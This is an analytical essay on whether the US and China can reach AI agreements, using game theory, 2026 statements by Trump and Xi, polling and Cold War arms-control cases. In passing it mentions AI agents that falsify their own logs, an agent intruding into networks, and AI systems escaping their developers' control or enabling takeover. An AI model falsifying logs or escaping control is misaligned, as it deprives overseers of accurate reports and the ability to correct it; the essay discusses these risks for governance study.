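Stalin may not have feared nuclear war enough to make sacrifices to prevent it, but Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did. At Reykjavik in October 1986 they discussed halving their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and removing medium-range missiles from Europe. Reagan then said he would be happy to abolish all nuclear weapons. The talks collapsed over the Strategic Defense Initiative, his project to shoot down missiles from space. Gorbachev wanted to confine its testing to laboratories for ten years, and Reagan refused.

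Reagan and Gorbachev each saw a vulnerability that the other thought imaginary. Reagan wanted the missile shield as insurance in case a country cheated and kept a few missiles, and he compared it to the gas masks that countries kept after they banned poison gas. He offered to share the technology, but Gorbachev replied that the Americans wouldn't even share milking machines. Gorbachev worried that the United States would build weapons in space while the Soviet Union disarmed.

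Historians don't attribute the failure to these fears alone. Frances FitzGerald's *Way Out There in the Blue* stresses Reagan's personal faith in the system, which led him to give up a great deal to protect something nobody knew how to build. Gorbachev told Reagan that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he accepted tests in space, which illustrates Putnam's second level. Reagan would have faced resistance too, because his military chiefs and Margaret Thatcher were alarmed at how much he had offered.

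Four months later Gorbachev dropped his condition for a deal on medium-range missiles, and the two governments signed a treaty in 1987, although the Strategic Defense Initiative was still going. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* gives some of the credit to Soviet scientists who persuaded Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield. In terms of the decision rule, Gorbachev lowered *L*. He and Reagan had feared nuclear war all along, so too little fear of catastrophe had not been the obstacle.

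Kokotajlo argues that advanced AI would be much more dangerous to the country that owns it than nuclear weapons are, since a missile is very unlikely to strike its owner. Someone could also use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, and a nuclear arsenal is little help with that. If Kokotajlo is right, leaders have a reason to slow down that Truman and Reagan did not have, even when they expect to win the race, but it will only influence them if they believe it.

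### What Trump and Xi said in 2026

Trump mostly said he didn't believe the catastrophe would happen. On September 13, a day after Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen", and that "whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). The next day he said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). In a phone call to a technology conference that month, he called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax" (Financial Express, *'China has no guardrails'*).

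On September 24, as Xi arrived at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Xi then named AI first among the subjects to discuss and said both countries had a responsibility to keep it "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). Two days later, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of a year or more, CBS News reported.

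Beliefs like these are enough to explain a refusal without psychology. If the catastrophe won't happen, *p*₀ is zero and an agreement gains nothing. If whoever wins AI wins everything, the strategic loss is closer to 100 than to 10, so a 10 per cent chance of it is an expected loss of 10 instead of 1. The commentator Bill O'Reilly said in December that Trump believes China would use AI to "dominate the world", according to IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026). This is O'Reilly's interpretation, but it fits what Trump has said himself.

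Trump's tone changed in November. Before leaving for Shenzhen, he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI's risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails, so long as they didn't put the country in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He added that China had no guardrails. After meeting Xi, he told NBC that they both thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. He also said that both leaders want regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, which cites Fox News. But on December 4, iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) still described him as not sharing the fears about AI and rejecting any slowdown.

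He seems to have moved from denying the danger to accepting some precautions that don't set his country back in the race. An incident channel meets that condition, but a cap on training plainly does not. The Los Angeles Times describes his team as divided, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the advocate of modest, voluntary guardrails.

Xi's public words are harder to interpret. An American official told the Los Angeles Times that Xi's remarks reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. But it is easy to call for human control, and any common limit would restrain the leading country more than the one behind. When Xi opened the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 18, he called for deeper cooperation on AI mainly as a source of growth, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*.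 Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the new American name for AI by saying that it "respects the US side's wording", which avoids a quarrel without committing China to anything. None of these statements shows what Xi would give up to reduce the danger.

### Pressure from companies and voters

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei in September. In a second essay in November, Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, and restrictions on advanced models that fail safety requirements. These domestic rules make a deal with Beijing easier to imagine, but they are not themselves a deal. A president may also suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules they could afford more easily than their smaller rivals could, although Amodei wants the rules to apply mainly to developers of the most advanced systems.

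Employees have pressed their own companies for longer. In June 2024, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter asking for the freedom to warn the public about risks. Such people matter to a leader who doesn't know whom to believe, because they have seen the systems and often stand to lose money by speaking out.

The American public is worried too. The AP-NORC Center surveyed 2,140 adults in late September, and 64 per cent said that AI was developing too fast, while 8 per cent said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought the pace too fast. About eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is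 developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

In a survey of 2,051 adults a week earlier, most people wanted AI to slow down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China, as CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports. When a December 2025 poll made registered voters choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

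An agreement that slows both countries and keeps the American lead is about the only policy that would satisfy the people in the CBS survey, but it is also the agreement Beijing has least reason to sign. Voters may care more about more immediate problems. In the midterm elections, people in both parties opposed unlimited data centres, which KJZZ links to noise and environmental damage. A politician can respond to those complaints with a local planning rule.

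The elections may still have helped to change Trump's tone. Soon after Democrats won a sweeping victory, he told CBS that he was ready to work with them on safeguards. KJZZ also reports that when he announced the joint guardrails, he was struggling with growing technical outages that had led him to replace his cyber director. The elections, the outages and Xi all pushed him toward safeguards within three weeks, so nobody outside the White House can tell which mattered.

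### Would a crisis open the way?

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House think that rapid progress on global AI rules may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore, and that a crisis could bring this about. A crisis would give leaders less time to decide and weaken the people who normally block decisions. It would also make the danger visible, so leaders would give more weight to the gain from an agreement and get credit for acting.

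Three crises led to different levels of international cooperation. In 2007 and 2008, banks failed in all the major economies at once, officials understood how the trouble spread, and finance ministries and central banks already had the powers to act. Governments then created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on new capital rules for banks. In 2017, the WannaCry software, which locked people's files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its cyber defences, but very little international regulation followed, because no international body had the authority or a mechanism ready. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly acted separately, although by some estimates there were at least 19 million more deaths than normal.

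Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis that hurts all the major powers equally offers the best chance, provided the institutions already exist. They admit that crises have not reliably produced good governance. They picked their cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so the cases don't show how often a crisis leads to an agreement, or whether governments ever reach one without a crisis. Gorbachev dropped his condition in 1987 without a new confrontation forcing him to. Chernobyl, which Wilkinson and colleagues also cite, did lead within months to a binding convention on reporting nuclear accidents. But that convention didn't require anyone to give up reactors, and the disaster had given neither superpower a reason to think the other was attacking.

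An AI crisis might well raise both the gain leaders see in an agreement and the cost they expect if the rival exploits it. If an American AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, only China would be harmed, and people there would wonder whether it was deliberate. A crisis might lead the president in the example to count 80 per cent of the gain instead of 30, so that it is worth 1.6 to him. But if he also comes to think that the rival is twice as likely to exploit an agreement, the cost rises from 1 to 2, and he still refuses.

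Alarming events have led great powers to compete as well as cooperate. Hiroshima showed what an atomic bomb could do, and it prompted both Baruch's plan for international control of atomic energy and Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Washington spent more on missiles and science. The pandemic threatened both the United States and China, but their officials spent much of it blaming each other. Bessent responded in a similar way to cyberattacks that used Chinese AI models, calling the American lead the best defence, The Straits Times reported.

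Kokotajlo offers a more hopeful comparison. Germany forced the United States and the Soviet Union to work together in the Second World War, and their staffs planned the war in constant contact even though the two countries distrusted each other and Soviet spies were inside the Manhattan Project. But both governments could see who the enemy was. With AI, rival governments would first have to agree that the danger came from the technology rather than from each other.

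The incidents of 2026 have so far led to a channel and a promise of guardrails. Two months after the breach at Hugging Face, Trump was still talking of a hoax. Presumably only something much worse would make him or Xi accept inspectors. If that were an AI system that had already escaped its developers' control, a treaty might come too late to stop it.

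## When can cooperation hold without inspectors or a court?

Governments that refuse inspectors can still threaten to retaliate against cheating. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. Two rivals may leave each other's satellites alone because a country that shot one down could expect to lose its own. Whether the threat is enough depends largely on how soon the victim notices the cheating and how much the cheat can gain before then.

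### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the United States and China each choose, just once, between holding back their most advanced AI projects and racing ahead. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 1, because they spend heavily, take risks and end up level. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Washington does better by racing if Beijing holds back (5 rather than 3) and also if Beijing races (1 rather than 0), and Beijing can reason the same way. In this game, which game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3.

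Restraint becomes possible if the two governments face the same choice repeatedly. In each period, a government receives *T* if it cheats while the other shows restraint, *R* if both show restraint, and *P* if both race. Governments care less about later periods, and δ is the weight they put on the next period compared with this one. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one period later and 0.81 if it comes two periods later. A low δ can mean that a leader is impatient or doubts the arrangement will last.

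Now let both governments follow a simple rule, which is to hold back until they catch the other racing and then to race for ever. A government that always holds back gets *R* in every period, and the total is worth:

*R* + δ*R* + δ²*R* + … = *R*/(1 − δ)

With *R* = 3 and δ = 0.9, that is 30. A government that cheats gets *T* until the other side responds, and *P* in every period after that. If the detection lag is *k* periods, cheating is worth:

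[(1 − δᵏ)*T* + δᵏ*P*]/(1 − δ)

Restraint holds if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives *R* ≥ (1 − δᵏ)*T* + δᵏ*P*, which rearranges to:

δᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, the right side is one half. Since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48, restraint is worth more than cheating for lags of up to six periods. Restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 at a lag of six and 30.9 at a lag of seven.

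Fearon derives the same condition for continuous time. In his version, a government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year would tolerate a detection lag of almost seven years with these payoffs. So an agreement can survive slow detection, provided that a rival's cheating does only limited harm.

He also shows that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the country with the worse terms has more reason to break them. If a freeze on chips gave China a payoff of only 2 from mutual restraint, China would comply only if the United States could detect cheating within two periods.

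### When cheating can win the race

If one state cheats on an AI agreement, the others might lose much more than money. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the common belief that whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking, will gain a "decisive strategic advantage". On this view, the winner could then take control of everyone else, for instance by military force.

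Suppose that a government which cheats undetected has a probability *q* = 0.25 of a permanent win worth *W* = 5 in every later period. After the lag it no longer expects *P* = 1. It expects:

(1 − *q*)*P* + *qW* = 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5 = 2

The right side of the condition rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or two thirds. Since 0.9³ is 0.73 and 0.9⁴ is 0.66, the tolerable lag falls from six periods to three. At *q* = 0.5, a government that cheats can expect 3 per period even after the other side finds out, the same as it would get from restraint, so no lag is short enough, however patient both governments are. Fearon argues more generally that retaliation stops working when cheating today changes who is stronger tomorrow. In a civil war, for example, a faction that seizes the state can use it to eliminate its opponents.

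The leading country probably has a better chance, *q*, of winning through a secret project. If *q* were 0.4 for the United States and 0.1 for China, the United States would keep to the deal only with a lag of one period, while China would keep to it with a lag of five. The agreement would need the one-period lag to hold, so it could fail because the stronger country is more tempted to cheat.

But these numbers may also understate the danger of racing. If mutual racing risked a catastrophe and was worth −3 instead of 1, the tolerable lag in the original example would rise from six periods to thirteen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination, and they argue that racing is against even the likely winner's interest because it raises the risk of war and of losing control of AI. If they are right, *T* may be lower than *R*, in which case neither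 country has a reason to cheat.

They illustrate the view they reject with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, which also give a threshold of one half. They warn that only the order of these payoffs matters, and the same caution applies to the numbers here. The model helps show what moves the limit. Leaders' beliefs about the race matter as much as the true odds, and a president who thinks that "whoever wins AI wins" has in effect assumed a high *q*.

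### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the victim eventually learns of a violation and that both sides recognise it as one, but real evidence is often ambiguous. American analysts might see a Chinese data centre using far more electricity than usual and suspect a forbidden training run, when the operator has simply gained customers. Under the rule of permanent retaliation, that mistake would end cooperation for good. With a 5 per cent chance of such a false alarm in each period, the arrangement lasts 20 periods on average and is worth about 24 instead of 30, so each government has less to lose by cheating.

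A government could retaliate for a few periods and then return to restraint. This limits the harm from mistakes but also reduces the penalty for cheating. Both sides must also agree on what a fair response is. Otherwise, each can treat the other's punishment as a fresh violation and they can keep retaliating endlessly (Verdier 2015, *The dilemma of informal governance with outside option as solution*). Inspectors can therefore be useful even when satellites provide early warning, because they may establish facts that both governments accept.

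The condition also omits the payoff to a country that holds back while its rival cheats. That payoff could be 0 or −100 without changing the formula, which tests only whether a country gains by cheating. A leader deciding whether to trust a rival would care a great deal about that payoff, especially if he wasn't sure how the rival saw the race.

Cooperation could also break down if the game has a known last round. If both governments knew when superintelligence would arrive and settle everything, neither would fear retaliation afterwards, so both would cheat just before that date. Expecting this, they would have no reason to hold back in the period before, and so on back to the present. Fearon notes that cooperation need not unravel in this way if the players don't share a firm belief about the date. Uncertainty about when superintelligence will arrive may therefore help an agreement last.

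Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary draft *The Tragedy of Productivity*, claims that AI meets none of the conditions for this kind of cooperation, namely patient players, endless repetition and actions that others can observe. The claim seems too broad, because a rival can see a very large data centre from above, although it can't see a new algorithm.

### Why governments leave agreements loose

Governments often make agreements without safeguards such as monitoring and procedures for settling disputes, even though promises between states are already hard to believe. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman calls this puzzling.

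Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, explains that governments sometimes prefer informal agreements because they can reach them quickly and quietly and later change or abandon them. Informal agreements also avoid publicly staking a country's reputation on keeping its word, as a treaty does, and don't have to get through a legislature, as a treaty may. They can still address grave matters, and one ended the Cuban missile crisis. Informality has considerable advantages for AI. Trump and Xi could agree to keep AI agents out of each other's hospitals without the 67 Senate votes a treaty could require, and they could revise the agreement as the agents changed.

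The same features make the promise less reliable. Lipson gives the example of American and Israeli intelligence, which share information while spying on each other. American officials accepted some spying as normal but considered a paid agent inside their own services a serious violation. The informal understanding left the boundary unclear, even though the two countries had signed secret accords to clarify matters. Washington and Beijing trust each other much less, and they would have to draw a similar line between ordinary hacking and an AI attack.

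Economists have another reason to expect loose terms. They call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation, because nobody foresaw some situations or because writing rules for all of them would have taken too much work. A treaty written in 2020 would probably not have covered AI agents that falsify their own logs. Within a country, a judge can fill such gaps in a contract, but Lipson observes that international agreements generally stay incomplete because no court has the power to complete them.

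In Verdier's model, gaps in an agreement reduce what countries gain from cooperating. Two countries gain if one of them gives way in each event, and a precise agreement settles in advance which one will. If the agreement covers only six events in ten, both countries claim to be in the right in the other four and lose the gain from those events. Negotiators sometimes leave a gap on purpose to make progress on other matters, but the dispute tends to come back later.

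This argument supports muddling through less than it first appears to. It explains why governments can't write precise rules for everything, but that doesn't mean they should do without a standing body. Verdier points out that a third party can settle the meaning of a vague clause after an event nobody foresaw. If AI is unpredictable, governments may need delegation more, because events their precise rules don't cover will arise sooner. They may still refuse to delegate. Vabulas (2011) argues that states turn to informal organisations when they want speed, flexibility, ambiguity or weaker enforcement. A government that wants weak enforcement will not see the lack of a court as a defect.

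Verdier also doubts that informal cooperation can last unless each country has another partner to turn to, so that it can leave an unreliable one instead of being exploited for years. Neither the United States nor China can replace the other with a country that has a comparable AI industry. Verdier's conclusion is more pessimistic than the one drawn from the repeated game because he thinks loose agreements are usually too vague to show who has cheated. His objection is therefore weaker against a simple informal promise whose breach would be obvious, such as a promise to answer the telephone.

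A government also learns little about the other side's intentions from a quick agreement. A government that spends months winning over its ministries and legislature shows its partner that it is serious. An informal promise takes almost no effort to make, so even a government that plans to break it can make it.

Koremenos (2011) wrote that, to her knowledge, nobody had systematically tested Lipson's insights. The reasons he gives are plausible, but they don't show how often informal agreements hold when a party is seriously tempted to cheat.

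### Are governments keeping only easy promises?

States mostly obey their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes them when they don't. Some legal scholars and political scientists attribute most violations to unclear wording, weak administration or changed circumstances. They think governments should resolve such problems through consultation and technical help, and that punishment may make matters worse. If they are right, the muddle-through approach looks more promising.

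Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, respond with a story about school orchestras. A school board member is pleased that her district has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. She goes to concerts there and in a district that has made no cuts, and counts equally few mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras may have switched to easier music. Governments also choose their treaties, and they may sign only those that require what they would have done anyway.

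Downs and colleagues argue that an agreement should be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. Deeper cooperation usually makes cheating more tempting, so enforcing it takes a larger threat. In one of their examples, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent and value the next period at 0.95 times the current one. A threat to abandon cooperation for two periods is enough to enforce a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even a threat to abandon it for ever supports a cut of only about 37 per cent.

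From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but ships discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Officials could check for the tanks in port and detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. Easier inspection and the threat of detention both contributed, so the case doesn't show which mattered more. It does suggest that governments should regulate things they can inspect, which is a reason to start with AI chips.

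By this standard, perfect compliance with the promises of 2026 would prove very little. If the United States and China launch no major military operation without human involvement for the next ten years, they may have given up nothing they wanted, so their compliance would give no reason to expect them to obey a limit on training frontier models.

Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more to deepen cooperation than punishment and dispute settlement combined. They also accept that the missile and conventional arms treaties at the end of the Cold War required deep cuts without strong enforcement provisions, though they suspect that the collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this. Verdier notes that non-binding agreements may be more ambitious than binding ones, even if governments comply with them less faithfully.

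Fearon replies that if fear of cheating kept leaders from making deep agreements they wanted, they should be unhappy about it and looking for better ways to monitor each other. Downs and colleagues don't show that American and Soviet leaders felt this way about arms control. Trump and Xi have shown little public sign of feeling this way either. In September and November 2026 they asked for dialogue and guardrails but made no public effort to make a strict limit verifiable. This suggests they don't yet want such a limit enough for inspection to be the main obstacle.

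A shallow agreement can still do some good. For example, an agreement between governments to telephone each other early about a runaway AI agent might help. Downs and colleagues' objection applies mainly to people who expect the success of such calls to predict how a cap on AI training would fare.

### Patience helps enforcement and hurts bargaining

The repeated game has only one way to cooperate, but real governments must first choose among many possible agreements, and they will disagree about which is best. Fearon argues that the more both sides care about the future, the easier an agreement is to enforce, but the more they gain by holding out for better terms.

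He models the negotiations as a war of attrition. Two states prefer different agreements, but both would rather have either one than none, and each waits for the other to give in. While they wait, they both go without the benefits of cooperation. In one of his examples, leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year and reach a deal within a year about 63 per cent of the time. If they discounted it by only 5 per cent, the same formula would give about 39 per cent, because leaders who give more weight to the future have more to gain from holding out for better terms.

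Fearon finds this pattern in the trade talks of the 1960s, where negotiators made key concessions only when the American government's authority to make a deal was about to expire. He also finds it in the early Cold War, when US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles saw an advantage in waiting because he thought the Soviet economy couldn't keep up the arms race forever. American and Chinese leaders could now make the same calculation about AI. American leaders think their country is ahead, and Chinese leaders may think theirs can catch up, so each side has a reason to expect better terms later.

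A shared fear of catastrophe wouldn't guarantee a quick deal. Suppose the United States and China both wanted a permanent limit on AI chips that allowed China between 50 and 60 for every 100 in the United States. The exact number would matter far more in a permanent agreement than in a six-month one, so each government might hold out for better terms while both continued to race.

Fearon's result depends on a choice between two fixed deals, but governments can usually propose something in between. In some models that allow this, they agree at once. Delay can return when neither side knows how badly the other needs an agreement, because a government may hold out to look tough. Fearon also expects governments to agree sooner when delay hurts them more. If leaders came to believe that every month of racing carried a serious risk of disaster, they would have less reason to haggle. He acknowledges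 that his evidence isn't a proper test, because it is hard to measure how much leaders care about the future.

Fearon's theory fits the texts of 2026. He predicts that governments that don't expect to be able to enforce an agreement will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. Washington and Beijing have signed something vague, but leaders who saw little danger in AI would probably do the same, so the texts alone can't show which explanation is right.

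### How fast is diplomacy compared with AI?

Suppose the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete by themselves doubles every four months. In a dispute that lasted twelve months, it would double three times, so the governments would finish the argument facing systems that could handle tasks eight times as long. The result is very sensitive to the pace, as these examples show:

| Delay | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
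|---|---|---|---|
| 84 days, from an AI agent's intrusion in Australia until Australia learned of it | 1.6 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 12 months, an imagined dispute over a violation | 8 times | 3.3 times | 2 times |
| 28 months, from the US–China talks in Geneva to the agreement on a new dialogue | 128 times | 16 times | 5 times |

These multiples measure the length of tasks, not danger. A system that can work eight times as long isn't eight times as useful to an army, and a small improvement could matter more than a large one if it let AI take over AI research. The trend may also slow. The long gap after the Geneva talks had political causes, including a change of president, so it doesn't show how quickly the two governments could act if they were frightened.

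In the repeated game, faster progress makes cooperation harder to sustain by raising *q*, the chance that a hidden project wins outright. Suppose that a project has a 10 per cent chance of gaining a decisive lead in each doubling that it stays hidden. After seven doublings, the cumulative chance is 52 per cent, and no threat of retaliation can deter cheating. Seven doublings take 28 months at the fastest pace in the table and seven years at the slowest. A detection lag short enough for cooperation to hold with one technology could therefore be too long with another, even with the same governments and the same spies.

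Detailed agreements can also go out of date quickly. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, and negotiators take two years to agree on a training limit, a model trained at that limit could be as capable as one that would have needed nine times the computation when talks began. They would have to renegotiate the limit before anyone ratified it. A loose promise to prevent dangerous training wouldn't become outdated like this, but the two governments might never agree on what it prohibited.

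Using the director-general's emergency power in MIRI's draft would be faster than negotiating a new treaty, and probably faster than a meeting between presidents. But it works only if the United States and China have already accepted the kind of delegation they now avoid. Agreements that are detailed but hard to change are therefore the least suited to situations that need a fast response.

Some violations of an AI agreement are also much easier to hide than others, so no single detection lag applies to the whole agreement. Governments may detect the construction of a forbidden site within weeks, but they may take years to detect the use of a forbidden training method, if they detect it at all.

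Private companies complicate retaliation further. The model treats each country as a single player, but an American company could break an understanding with Beijing without the president's knowledge. In the Australian case, even OpenAI didn't know at first. If China punished the United States for such an accident, Washington might respond by supervising its companies more closely. If it couldn't control them, the punishment would achieve nothing. The scholars who prefer consultation to punishment are partly right, since many incidents will be failures of management. But a government could also blame a company for something it had ordered, and China would need more than consultation to tell the difference.

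Retaliation is most likely to work where the victim notices the harm quickly and can recover from it. An AI agent's intrusion into a hospital network may meet both conditions, because the hospital can see that its computers have failed and can eventually restore them. A secret attempt to build superintelligence may meet neither. If the attempt succeeded, the system's owner might be too powerful to punish, and if the system escaped its owner's control, punishing anyone would be pointless.

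## How have loose and detailed agreements between rivals fared?

The United States has made both loose and detailed agreements with Moscow and Beijing since the 1950s. If retaliation works best where a victim notices the harm quickly and can recover from it, loose agreements should have done well under those conditions and badly elsewhere. Ten cases roughly support this. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty, but it counts as loose here because it has no inspectors and leaves much open to interpretation.

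| Arrangement | Promise | Means of checking | Disputes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61 | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stop testing | Seismographs and air samples | No procedure | Held almost three years, then the Soviet Union resumed |
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | Keep a direct link open | Routine test messages | No procedure | Leaders used it in several crises |
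| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Warships and aircraft avoid dangerous manoeuvres | The crews themselves | Naval attachés and a yearly meeting | Far fewer serious incidents |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | No biological weapons | No inspectors | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale |
| Nuclear withdrawals, 1991 | Withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons | No agreed checks | No procedure | Both withdrew thousands; doubts remain about Russia |
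| Obama–Xi cyber pledge, 2015 | No government theft of trade secrets to help companies | Security firms and intelligence agencies | Regular talks between ministers | Theft fell, then returned |
| US–China military channels, from 1998 | Discuss safety at sea and in the air | The crews themselves | The same channels | Beijing suspended talks and left calls unanswered |
| SALT I, 1972 | Freeze missile launchers and limit missile defences | Satellites | Standing Consultative Commission | Limits mostly held, while warheads multiplied |
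| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destroy all ground-launched missiles of medium range | Inspectors until 2001, then satellites and intelligence | Special Verification Commission | 2,692 missiles destroyed; the treaty ended in 2019 after a Russian violation |
| New START, 2010 | At most 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Up to 18 inspections a year, data exchanges, satellites | Bilateral Consultative Commission | Limits held for years; inspections stopped in 2020; expired in 2026 |

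### Two navies and a yearly meeting

In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships twice in two days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past an American aircraft carrier. Captains on both sides had for years been cutting across each other's formations and aiming guns at each other, and either government could have mistaken this harassment for the start of an attack.

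The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is essentially a traffic code for the American and Soviet navies. Captains must keep clear of the other navy's formations, signal before they manoeuvre close by, and refrain from mock attacks. Soviet negotiators also wanted a fixed minimum distance between ships, but the Americans refused, so the text doesn't set one. Naval attachés pass on complaints, and officers from both navies meet once a year to review the incidents, with no outsiders involved and no rulings issued.

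In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones found that serious incidents had become much rarer, although captains still occasionally broke the rules. The navies kept meeting after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, killing 269 people.

Both navies gained from the first day because their sailors were less likely to die in an accident, and neither had to give up any ships. The crew of a threatened ship saw the breach happen and knew whose ship was responsible, so their captain could respond in kind that afternoon. In repeated-game terms, the temptation to cheat was small and the detection lag was a few minutes.

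The agreement didn't settle where each side had a right to operate. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in waters that Moscow claimed and that Washington said its ships could cross. The two governments dealt with this dispute the next year in a separate statement on the law of passage.

An AI agent that gets into a hospital's computers by accident is somewhat like a warship on a collision course, since neither government wants it to happen and the victim soon notices. But investigators may need weeks to find out whose agent it was, whereas a warship can be identified by its flag.

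### Calls that nobody answered

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. In the Lawfare article *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) explains that the existing means of communication were too slow for a nuclear crisis. The Soviet ambassador in Washington had to give urgent telegrams to a messenger and hope that he wouldn't stop on the way. Ruhl adds that leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

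A hotline message from 1967 resembles what an AI incident channel might carry. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and American aircraft took off towards the war zone. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Moscow would soon have been able to tell if the aircraft did anything else, but a Chinese official who is told that an American AI agent is not meant to cause harm has no comparable way to check.

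China and the United States have had less success. Their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone senior in Beijing. The two countries added a defence telephone link in 2008, but after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China refused the American defence secretary's request for a call.

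By then Beijing had also cancelled the maritime talks in protest at a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. VOV World reported that the two sides resumed the talks in Honolulu in 2024, holding them for the first time since December 2021. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

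The Soviet case probably differed because the Soviet navy sailed all over the world and wanted the same safety that the Americans did. China mainly objects to American ships and aircraft near its own coast. Safer encounters make it easier for the Americans to keep coming, so Beijing has less to gain from rules. That lets it treat the talks as a favour to withdraw when it is angry, which is when both sides most need them.

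In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren view the maritime talks more favorably and propose them as a model for a standing dialogue on AI. They say that Washington and Beijing can sustain such dialogues if they meet regularly, keep the scope narrow and both see some value in the talks. Beijing may well see more value in AI talks, because a dangerous accident could begin in either country. Still, the maritime talks involve the same two governments and much the same promise as the 2026 AI channel, so they are probably the best available guide to how Beijing would use that channel in a crisis.

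### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention lets members keep germs and toxins only in types and amounts that have a peaceful or protective purpose. A government that suspects another of breaking the treaty can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the convention and at about the same time greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980 but couldn't prove them, and some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir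 Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Two years later, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

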